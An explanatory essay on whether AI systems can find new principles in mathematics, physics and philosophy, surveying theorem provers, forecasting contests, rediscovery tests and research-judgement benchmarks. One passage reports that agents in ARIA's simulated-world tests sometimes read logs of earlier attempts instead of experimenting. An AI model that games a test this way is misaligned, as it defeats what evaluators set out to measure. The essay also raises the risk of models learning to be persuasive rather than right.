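The program LEO-II discovered the inconsistency in Gödel's manuscript in 2013, more than 40 years after he wrote it, and its users then needed considerable time to work out what its proof meant. Gödel's definition of necessary existence uses a thing's *essence*, a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties. Scott had added that the thing must have the essence itself. Without that clause, being different from oneself is an essence of everything, because nothing could have that property and so it implies every other. A thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must be had by something, so necessary existence would require something to differ from itself. Nothing could therefore exist necessarily, but assumption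 5 implies that something could.

The last result in the table confirmed an objection that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had made in 1987. If it rained in Vienna this morning, the God-like being has the property of existing in a world where it did. Being God-like is its essence, so being God-like necessarily implies that property. Since a God-like being necessarily exists, it necessarily rained in Vienna this morning. The same reasoning works for any fact, so nothing could have been otherwise.

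Most philosophers take this result as a reason to reject at least one assumption, and in 1990 C. Anthony Anderson proposed a weaker set that avoids it. But someone who agrees with Spinoza that nothing could have been otherwise could welcome the result. The programs showed what follows from the assumptions, but not whether to accept them.

Consistency settles even less. If a universe contains only one pebble and could not have been different, and "positive" means "true of the pebble", then all five assumptions hold and the pebble is God-like. So the assumptions can all be true even if nothing exists that most people would call God. To show that such a God exists, someone would have to explain what "positive" means and why the assumptions are true of it, and no theorem prover can check that explanation.

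### Forecasting contests

Forecasting also lacks proofs, but forecasts can eventually be checked against events. One common scoring rule penalizes a forecaster by (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability she gave. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. Honest forecasts therefore do best in the long run, and scoring them doesn't require judging the reasoning behind them.

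On this test, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

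This is good evidence that AI systems can weigh evidence about the real world as well as derive conclusions from axioms. But these questions had clear answers within months, and a forecaster can do well on them by combining news reports with data on how often similar events have happened. Like Deutsch's oracle, a system could predict well without explaining anything, so the contests don't show whether AI can find new principles.

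### Attempts to rediscover physics

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three kinds: new predictions or solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, it listed AI discoveries of new predictions and new laws, but none of a new principle comparable to those of relativity. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That is impressive, but somebody had already posed both problems.

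Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models are structurally unable to find new principles. He divides reasoning into deduction (drawing conclusions from premises), induction (generalising from many cases) and *abduction* (proposing a new explanation). Einstein couldn't have deduced the premises of general relativity, because deduction starts from premises, and he had too little data to reach them by induction. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar point about Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object gives off infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this result by assuming that energy comes in amounts of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. Nothing in classical physics suggested this assumption.

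These examples show that discovery can require abduction, but not that language models are incapable of it. A model can generate a thousand new premises and work out what each would imply. Shalyt and colleagues think the harder part is judging which premises are worth years of work, since new ones are easy to produce. They also point out that Lean can't help with this judgment because it isn't designed to detect when axioms need replacing.

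As a direct test, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier, because Einstein had already published a central idea of the theory, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on past breakthroughs more generally.

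Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes two attempts at such a test. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on texts from before 1900, then described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics books. Another team used a cut-off of 1930, but their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of the texts were misdated or contained later material.

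Hla's failure is weak evidence about today's leading models. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, his model had 3.3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020, and learned from about 22 billion tokens. Researchers may not be able to fix this by training a bigger model, because the amount of surviving text from before 1900 is limited.

They could instead use a modern model and disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with a model of 20 billion adjustable numbers. For each scientific episode, the model had to say which of two proposals reinterpreted the subject. In one episode, for example, the choice was between dark energy and grey dust as explanations of why distant exploding stars look faint. The model got each episode 12 times, and could reach 50% by guessing:

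| Episode | With the real names | With the names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The model could still identify relativity when the names were disguised, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. It seems to have relied heavily on what it remembered. But names also helped with the invented episodes, which it can't have read about, so they probably provided useful meaning too. A scientist who had to choose between theories about "X" and "Y" might also do badly.

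Artificial worlds avoid the problem of memory, because nobody has written about their laws. The British research agency ARIA (2026) had AI agents run experiments in simulated worlds to discover hidden rules. In early runs, when logs of previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of doing new experiments. That is sensible if the goal is just to get the answer, but it means the test no longer measures whether agents can discover the rules through experiments.

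### Judging which research is worth doing

Scientists often have to choose a project long before they know how it will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test had 92 pairs in which a confident researcher judged one proposal clearly better. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

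Models had become much better at mathematics by then, so the rerun is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that mathematical success doesn't automatically bring good judgement. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, and the models may have given too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53% before discussion and filtering, so the labels may be a poor guide to which proposals would have worked.

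Models do much better when they can see results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This suggests that the models are weak at judging ideas without feedback, not at research judgement as a whole.

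*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by AI with papers that people later published. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study checked against papers from 2026. The models found the right general topics and methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave their lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. This is evidence against the possibility that the models had spotted opportunities that people missed, though the reviewers might have overlooked the same opportunities.

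Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong, and found that only 12 contained real physics errors. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. They could correct the tests because physicists agree on how to work out the right answer. But if a model disagrees with researchers about a proposal that nobody has tried, nobody can say who is right.

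### Tests of philosophical reasoning

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test philosophical reasoning that doesn't require agreement on the answers. Its main benchmark contains 560 short texts that defend a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that people can often judge an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion.

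Another benchmark checks consistency. For instance, a model shouldn't rate "A and B" as more probable than A. The third covers decision theory, including *Newcomb's problem*, in which you can take a closed box alone or take an open box containing $1,000 as well. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Philosophers agree on these averages but not on what to do, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed when you choose. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark scores only questions with agreed answers.

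In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, where random guessing scores 0. A model could realistically score at most about 91, because experts' ratings are noisy. The noise limits scores on the first benchmark to about 85, and that benchmark counts for 60% of the index (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91). Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Fable 5 already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly.

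This is the best evidence so far that AI systems are improving at philosophy, but it measures only part of the subject. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could partly be learning to match one person's views. The index doesn't yet include a score for coming up with arguments. A model can also be consistent and wrong, as believers in the acid theory of ulcers were.

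### Whether scaling will close the gaps

The optimistic case is that the same skills matter everywhere. Mathematicians and philosophers both look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. LEO-II, a far less capable system than today's, found an error in Gödel's manuscript that people had missed for decades. Forecasting shows that a large gap can disappear quickly. Developers can also train models on anything with a clear outcome, including past events, experiments and artificial worlds. If argument ratings keep improving too, models may soon judge arguments about as well as experts do.

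The pessimistic case is that AI has progressed where feedback was available. Cooper and colleagues observe that training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse where nobody can verify the answer. Experts could reward arguments they find convincing, but a model might then learn to be convincing instead of right. If McGinn is correct that people lack the concepts to explain consciousness, a model that learns from human writing may lack them too.

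In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski describes a legal code that Prussia introduced in 1794, with more than 17,000 articles meant to cover every possible situation. It left technical terms undefined, so readers had to go back to Roman law, and it failed to cover many cases. Judges couldn't use earlier decisions as precedents and had to rely on their own interpretation. Kucharski concludes that mathematics can't determine what is good, fair or equal. The example shows that writing more rules doesn't remove the need for judgement, but a language model isn't a list of rules, and it might learn judgement from examples as judges do.

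The two sides disagree mainly about whether skill at questions with clear answers carries over to questions without them. The evidence is mixed, since scores in philosophy have risen steadily while scores on TASTE have not. The optimists have a better case about the world, where experiments can eventually correct a mistaken theory, than about philosophy, where mistakes can survive for centuries.

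### Recognising success without an agreed test

In physics, success would be fairly easy to recognise. An AI system would have to propose a new principle and derive a surprising prediction from it, and experiments or observations would have to confirm the prediction, as those of the 1919 eclipse did for Einstein. If that never happens, there may be no simple principles left to find, or nobody may be able to test them. Shalyt and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the system's results in physics with its results in artificial worlds. If it finds hidden laws there but nothing new in the real world, the problem may lie partly in physics.

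*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes giving a system only the literature up to a certain date and scoring the research questions it produces by what scientists did in the next five years. This is practical, but a brilliant question that everyone ignored for ten years would score poorly.

Philosophers sometimes recognise success without an agreed test. Many used to think that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples, and most philosophers soon accepted that he was right. Bertrand Russell had already described a similar case, in which a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't know what time it is.

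An AI system would have done something comparable if it produced a new argument that survived years of criticism and changed the minds of philosophers who had defended the opposite view. An easier test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1948, when Russell's example appeared, and see whether it found the problem with justified true belief. Scarce text and wrong dates would make this test difficult, as they do in physics.

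The philosophers might also agree only because the system was persuasive. To check this, researchers could have it argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion to a similar group of philosophers. If it persuaded both groups equally often, their agreement would not be evidence that either argument was sound. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in some of its arguments and see whether the philosophers, or other AI systems with different training, noticed.

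Some disputes might survive even a perfect argument. If a system proved that a set of plausible assumptions implies that nothing could have been otherwise, a follower of Spinoza would keep the assumptions and most other people would reject one. Both would understand their own position better, but they would still disagree about whether anything could have been otherwise.
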